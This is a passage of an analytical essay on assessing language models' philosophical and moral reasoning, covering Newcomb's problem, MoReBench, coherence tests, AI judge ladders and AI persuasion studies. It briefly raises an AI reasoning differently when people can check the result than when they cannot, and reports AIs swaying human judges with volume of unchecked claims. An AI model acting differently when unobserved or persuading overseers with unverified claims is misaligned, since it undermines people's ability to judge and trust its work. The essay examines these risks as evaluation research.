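The models' training text could explain why more capable models favour one-boxing. LessWrong has published a great deal of writing that defends it, and some of the replies call the predictor "Omega", a name more common there than among academic philosophers. A more capable model may have absorbed more of that writing, in which case competence and one-boxing would increase together even if competence didn't cause the preference. But the training text also includes decades of academic papers that defend two-boxing. None of the nine models in the June 2025 test mentioned functional decision theory, which one would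 expect to come up if they were simply repeating LessWrong. However, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

The same post gives more direct evidence that the forum's name can affect a model's answer. The experimenters had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against each other, and rewarded each copy for doing better than the group's average. Defecting beats the average whenever some of the others cooperate, so the training favoured defection. Before the training, Kimi never answered that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, and afterwards it did in 18 of 20 answers. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that situation, it answered yes in none of 20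 attempts, either before or after the training.

Developers may also have influenced the models. Ethan Perez, a co-author of the original study, works at Anthropic, and many people at AI companies come from the community around LessWrong. People who rate models' answers during training might also prefer the more cooperative-sounding ones. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* considers this possible but unlikely, because Newcomb's problem probably gets too little attention now. If the effect were particular to Anthropic, leaving out its models should considerably weaken the overall correlation between competence and preference, but it falls only from 0.80 to 0.78.

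That figure doesn't rule out copying between companies. If some developers train their models on the outputs of others, as people suspect some Chinese companies of doing, a preference that began in one company's models could spread to the rest. Agreement among the nine models would then be weaker evidence than if they had been trained independently. Copying can't be the full explanation, since the first model must have got its preference from somewhere.

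LessWrong and similar writing probably made one-boxing a familiar answer, and stronger models probably also followed the arguments for it better. How much each contributed is unknown. The training experiment shows that a preference can also change for reasons unrelated to argument. After training on the prisoner's dilemmas, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct, though nobody had given it a new argument for that theory. On the 130 questions about preferences, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and only 2 changed the other way. The experiment used an artificial setup chosen to make the effect easy to observe, so ordinary training may have a much weaker effect.

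### The same mark for every explanation

Suppose one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem, and a model chose it because it understood the problem better than most philosophers do. Under the match rule, the model gets no point. It would also get no point if it chose one box because its training data contained too much LessWrong, or because it picked up the preference from its developers or another company's model. The answer is the same in each case, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which explanation is correct.

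The share rule doesn't help either, because it gives every one-boxing model the same score on this question, 0.31, and every two-boxing model 0.39. Using only specialists' answers widens the gap to 0.21 against 0.73, but all one-boxing models still get the same score.

The Fable model shows the same problem, because its score would have changed although its abilities didn't. Its ordinary answer matched philosophers' and would have earned a point, but it would have lost that point when the prompt told it to set philosophers' opinions aside. The first answer may well have been deference, which isn't necessarily a fault, but a scorer would have credited it exactly like a considered defence of causal decision theory. Similarly, the training that made Kimi favour defection also moved it toward the theory behind philosophers' leading answer to Newcomb's problem. If Kimi's answer to that problem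 changed too, its agreement score would rise.

The 2020 survey had 40 main questions, so each is worth only 2.5 percentage points, and Newcomb's problem alone won't make a good model look bad. The effect would be larger if stronger models disagreed with philosophers for good reasons on many questions, since even a perfect model can score no higher than the proportion of leading answers that are true. Most of the survey's questions have no test like DTBench to show whether the models that disagree are more competent.

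### Where the comparison with Go fails

The analogy between one-boxing models and AlphaGo Zero fails first because people who disagree about a Go move disagree about whether it leads to a win, and enough games will show who was right. A tournament would not settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, because they already agree about how it would turn out. If a predictor read each program's code before filling the boxes, both sides would expect the one-boxing programs to earn about a thousand times as much. Two-boxers would deny, for Lewis's reason, that this made those programs more rational.

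A philosopher can decide that earnings are the right measure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* discusses Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealised conditions. Greene points out that, applied to people's general dispositions, this test favours one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. By this test, someone who can see the million in one box and the thousand in the other should leave the thousand behind. Some people will accept that advice and others will take it as a reason to reject the approach, whereas there is no such dispute about judging Go players by whether they win.

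AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have got its unusual moves from people. Language models, however, learn from human writing, and many people had argued for one-boxing before any model did. A one-boxing model may therefore be more like the network that Silver and colleagues trained to predict human moves than like AlphaGo Zero. It may have learned to predict what LessWrong users would say rather than what philosophers would.

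The quality of Go players' moves also showed whether copying the programs had helped them. By that measure, the Korean army's players failed to improve while their peers did better. If philosophers came to favour one box after years of discussing the problem with models, the next survey would record the change and the models' agreement scores would rise, but philosophy has no comparable measure to show whether the philosophers had corrected a mistake or made a new one.

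## Assessments that grade reasoning instead of conclusions

In the version of Newcomb's problem with the smaller prize, Grok 4's choice didn't follow from its calculation. An agreement score records only the choice, but a reader of the calculation would notice the mismatch, whichever theory of rational choice they prefer. Several researchers have built or proposed assessments that examine reasoning this way. For each, we can ask whether a model could do well by copying, whether the assessment rewards independent reasoning, and whether a system that reasoned better than its judges would get credit.

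### Criteria written by philosophers

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, to write marking criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others an AI has to act alone, as when a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

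Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria. Each criterion names one thing a good answer should contain or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed every list of criteria. Another language model marks each answer by checking it against the criteria one at a time. The score is roughly the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

A model should be able to argue for either verdict and still score well, although some criteria penalise illegal or harmful advice. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 dilemmas. One group of experts argued as well as they could for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group argued for the opposite one. The two groups' essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1. Grading against an answer key would have given one essay in each pair full marks and the other zero. Thirty pairs are too few to rule out a small bias.

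Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, all since superseded. On average, the models' reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. In a dilemma about an AI chess tutor, GPT-5-mini's reasoning included the point that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not.

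Length affects the scores because a model that writes more has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest version scored highest. To correct for length, Chiu and colleagues also report each model's score divided by the average length of its answers. This correction is crude, since a model that met the same criteria in half the space would score twice as high.

Copying is harder here than with the PhilPapers questions because half of the dilemmas are private, so nobody can train a model on their criteria. But a model could learn from the public half to list everyone affected, mention consent and consider long-term effects, which would earn points on dilemmas it had never seen. This isn't obviously gaming the test, since considering who is affected is part of moral reasoning. It's unclear how many points a model can earn this way without much reasoning about the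 particular case.

### What the criteria leave out

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models' low scores on MoReBench are mostly due to the way the test works. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing marking criteria for a dilemma, and used the same judge model to check how many of the philosophers' criteria appeared in each model's list.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria | Score for an ordinary analysis of the dilemma |
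|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know many more of the relevant considerations than their ordinary answers show. That may be right, but the small models' results allow another explanation. Mistral 7B, an early and fairly weak model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Perhaps any long list of broadly worded criteria will match most of another such list if the judge is lenient. One could test this by comparing the philosophers' criteria for one dilemma with a model's criteria for a different dilemma. If even those lists overlapped by 70%, a figure of 89% would be much less impressive.

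Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side had made. They chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that models had missed. Even there, lists from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out, while the philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models had left out. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.4 to 1. It also judged which points were unique, although a point counted only if a separate measure of text similarity supported that judgment. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that more points don't necessarily make a better analysis.

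These extra points show how a fixed list of criteria limits what a model can get credit for. A model gains nothing by noticing something the philosophers overlooked, and it can indirectly lose marks if the new point changes the whole problem. Suppose a model works out from the details of the medicine dilemma that the medicine will expire before it reaches the children. It may sensibly stop there and so miss most of the marks, which are for weighing honesty against the children's lives.

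The wording of the criteria also affects scores considerably. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics didn't meet a generality requirement in MoReBench's own instructions. Rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the smallest Llama model in the last column of the table.

### Reasonable answers that fit together

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three quarters compared models' judgments with a reference answer, often from crowd-workers and sometimes from experts. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and some of those just checked for contradictions and invented facts.

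None of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict. This is a problem for every assessment that grades reasoning. A model might choose a verdict because it is popular and then write an argument that fits, and a grader who sees only the text could easily give it full marks.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend dividing moral reasoning into steps and comparing models with human experts at each one. A model should identify the morally relevant facts, connect them with reasons, and combine those reasons into an argument for a sensible conclusion. Its verdict can differ from everyone else's as long as a reasonable person could hold it.

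Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an early test of this kind. Models and people analysed 12 cases in these steps. Judges compared the analyses without knowing which came from models, and rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the human ones. But 12 cases are very few, and Lazar already doubted such ratings because length and style often sway judges. His group's later tests rely less on these ratings.

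A standard of reasonableness allows philosophers to disagree, but it may exclude someone whose views are far ahead of theirs. Lazar counts an answer as reasonable if it is well reasoned and within the range that society accepts. In a society where nearly everybody approved of slavery, the case for abolition might have fallen outside that range. Lazar worries instead about views the range includes, such as a libertarianism built on selfish non-interference, which he finds unpleasant. He is unsure whether being reasonable would be enough for systems much more powerful than today's.

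He thinks the harder test is coherence, meaning whether a model's judgments about different cases make sense together. His group wrote series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before. A series might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models then chose 20 times between each statement and an unrelated one. A model with coherent priorities should choose the statement from the series more often as the outcome improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10%.

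A coherence test needs no answer key, and it could catch a model that simply copies philosophers' most popular answers. Snoswell and colleagues note that combining a group's judgments can easily produce a set that is inconsistent. Suppose that philosophers fall into three equal groups:

- The first thinks that earlier causes settle everything we do, and that this rules out free will, so nobody is free.
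- The second agrees that earlier causes settle everything, but thinks we are free anyway.
- The third thinks that such causes would rule out free will, but that they don't settle everything, so we are free.

Suppose the surveyed philosophers fall into three equal groups, and each group rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two: earlier causes settle everything, this would rule out free will, and we have free will. Each group is consistent, but every claim has two-thirds support. A model that gave the majority answer to all three questions would contradict itself and still get a perfect agreement score.

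A model could still pass by copying one consistent philosopher. Coherent beliefs can also be false. Bentham's Bulldog worries that careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, so an AI with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

### A competition for essays

Goodsell and Thornley's AI Philosophy Competition judges AI the way philosophers usually judge each other, by reading whole papers. Entrants can submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The essays must be mainly AI-generated, though entrants may give some guidance, and each entrant must explain how they produced the essays. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. First prize is $3,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

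An entrant can't win by looking up philosophers' opinions, because an essay that only reported them would show little originality. An AI could still borrow an argument from an obscure paper, but a panel with many specialisms is more likely to spot this than a single judge. The judges also disagree about many philosophical questions, so an entrant can't please all of them just by choosing a particular conclusion.

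It is harder to tell what a winning essay would show about the AI that wrote it. An entrant with good judgment might generate 500 essays and submit the best three, and a win would then partly reflect the entrant's judgment. The explanations of method should help the judges see how much the entrant contributed. Even so, the competition will show what people can get out of AI systems at their best, while someone who asks a chatbot about her mother's care will see an ordinary answer that no philosopher has selected.

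### A ladder of judges

The competition depends on human judges, who may be unable to follow systems that become much better than they are. Bentham's Bulldog proposes addressing this problem with a method called the escalating ladder. Philosophers would first grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. Once some AIs were somewhat better than most philosophers, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Developers could also run several ladders with different AIs and put more trust in conclusions on which the ladders converged.

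The plan assumes that judges can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog gave Parfit as an example, but most people who read Parfit today already know his reputation, which comes from colleagues who examined his arguments for decades. Judges of a new AI system would have no such reputation to rely on, and they would not have decades to examine its arguments.

Another argument for the assumption comes from computing, where checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It's hard to find two large primes whose product is a given number, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Snoswell and colleagues rely on this idea when they suggest using good checkers to help train models. Philosophical arguments have no such simple test, so a judge has to look for objections, and a weaker philosopher may miss the one that matters.

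The test of MoReBench's criteria provides a little direct evidence. Experts deliberately wrote poor, medium and good analyses, and the criteria separated them. This suggests that experts can describe the difference between bad work and work at their own level, and that another model can apply the description. The ladder also requires experts to distinguish work slightly above their level from work far above it, or from work that only looks better.

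One could test this assumption on questions that have agreed answers, such as the questions in DTBench about what each decision theory recommends. People who get about 60% of them right could read explanations from two models, one that gets 70% right and one that gets 90% right, without seeing the answers. If they usually preferred the better model's explanations, that would support the assumption, at least for this part of philosophy. If they did no better than chance, or preferred the longer explanations, that would cast doubt on even the first step of the ladder.

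Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability to recognise better work might run out at some level, although it would be a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly. The blogger also considers that the ladder might never reach the truth, because the ideal Kantian might be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. Even if different ladders converged, that might not show they had reached the truth. Today's models often agree on questions that divide philosophers, perhaps mainly because they learned from the same text.

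### Judges who can be persuaded

There is good evidence that AI systems can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Compared with a conversation about something else, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

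The systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether the people being persuaded felt that their partner had made things up.

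This is worrying for anyone who wants humans to judge reasoning. If an AI makes 40 points in favour of moral realism, a judge may be impressed after checking no more than five of them. MoReBench had a similar problem with length, although its judge was another AI and it used a formula to address the problem.

The people in these experiments were online volunteers with no reason to be wary, while a panel of philosophers would be looking for flaws. Knowledge of the subject seems to help only a little. The AI systems beat the human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the policy and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. Philosophical training may not protect judges, since it didn't make philosophers any less sensitive to the order and wording of moral cases.

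Time seems to help more. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An essay also can't answer a judge's every doubt with another paragraph, as a chatbot can. So it would be sensible to judge fixed texts of limited length and let judges return to them after a few weeks. The AI Philosophy Competition already has some of this protection, because it judges written essays and allows about three months before the results are due.

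Persuasiveness could do more damage on the ladder, because developers would choose later judges partly for how persuasive they are. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, which vary independently in competence and in how persuasively they write. If the judges respond only to competence, their favorite version will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in competence. If they respond equally to both qualities, it will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in each. If they respond twice as strongly to persuasiveness, it will be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in competence and 2.2 in persuasiveness.

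Competence still rises in all these cases, but the calculation assumes that competence and persuasiveness are unrelated. Good philosophers often qualify their claims and admit what they can't answer. If this makes their writing less persuasive, selecting for persuasiveness could reduce competence.

An advantage of the agreement score is that a model can't raise it by writing persuasively. This is a good reason to keep a few questions with near-unanimous answers as a check for gross error, alongside any other assessment. MoReBench falls between an answer key and open-ended judging. Its criteria are fixed before the model answers, so elegant writing shouldn't help much, but a model also gets no credit for an insight the experts didn't have. Judges need some freedom to recognise a new idea, and that freedom means persuasive writing can sway them.

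### Methods that work on questions with answers

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed an approach that doesn't require people to judge philosophy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed AI extending knowledge to subjects that people now treat as matters of subjective judgment, including philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog describes his plan for doing this and calls it arguably the most promising one.

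Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might prefer simple theories, while another might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases. The developers would then compare the AIs on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would put the philosophical questions to whichever AI did best, and people would have some reason to trust its answers.

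The plan would be useful in disputes that depend on how much weight simplicity deserves, such as whether holes are material objects. If the AIs that gave simplicity a lot of weight kept making better predictions, that would at least be a reason to give it more weight in philosophy too.

The first stage would also be hard to fake, because a model can't make events such as eclipses match its predictions. But an AI could reason one way when people can check the result and another way when they can't, so someone would have to confirm that the winner still used the same method for ethical questions.

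The larger doubt is whether the best method for science is also the best for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also raises this doubt, and suggests that answering moral questions correctly may depend on already having the right intuitions. Simple theories might do well in physics because nature happens to be simple, but whether morality is simple is itself a philosophical question. A sceptic about such plans has pointed out that cryptographers tend to be very intelligent and careful, yet most don't seem particularly good at philosophy.

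Chiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' scores for moral reasoning and their scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This is only weak evidence against the plan, because their test compared 14 models rather than methods of reasoning, and the length of the models' answers affected the scores.

The plan might also fail to identify a single best method. If two superintelligent AIs both answered nearly every checkable question correctly but disagreed about whether abstract objects exist, their records would give no reason to believe one rather than the other. The plan works best if methods that reach different philosophical conclusions also differ noticeably in how well they answer scientific questions.

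### How the assessments compare

The answers for the last two rows are the most speculative, since nobody has yet tried either plan.

| Assessment | Could a model do well by copying? | Does it reward independent reasoning? | Could it recognise work better than the judges'? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | Yes, with a list of leading answers | No | No, a model loses a point for correcting the field |
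| MoReBench | Partly, by learning which considerations usually earn points | Partly, since either verdict can score well | No, points the experts missed earn nothing |
| Step-by-step comparison with experts | Partly, if the stated reasons aren't the real ones | Yes, within the range of reasonable views | Perhaps, if the judges can set their own analysis aside |
| Coherence tests | Yes, from one consistent thinker, but not reliably from the majority | Only indirectly | They could detect greater coherence, but not whether the views are true |
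| AI Philosophy Competition | Not easily, though human help may raise the quality | Yes, if the judges are fair to views they reject | Probably, if it isn't too far above them |
| Escalating ladder | Yes, if the judges mistake persuasive writing for good philosophy | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if each generation can recognise better work than its own |
| Shulman's plan | Hardly at all on the checkable questions | Yes, on the checkable questions | Yes, if the best methods for science also work in philosophy |
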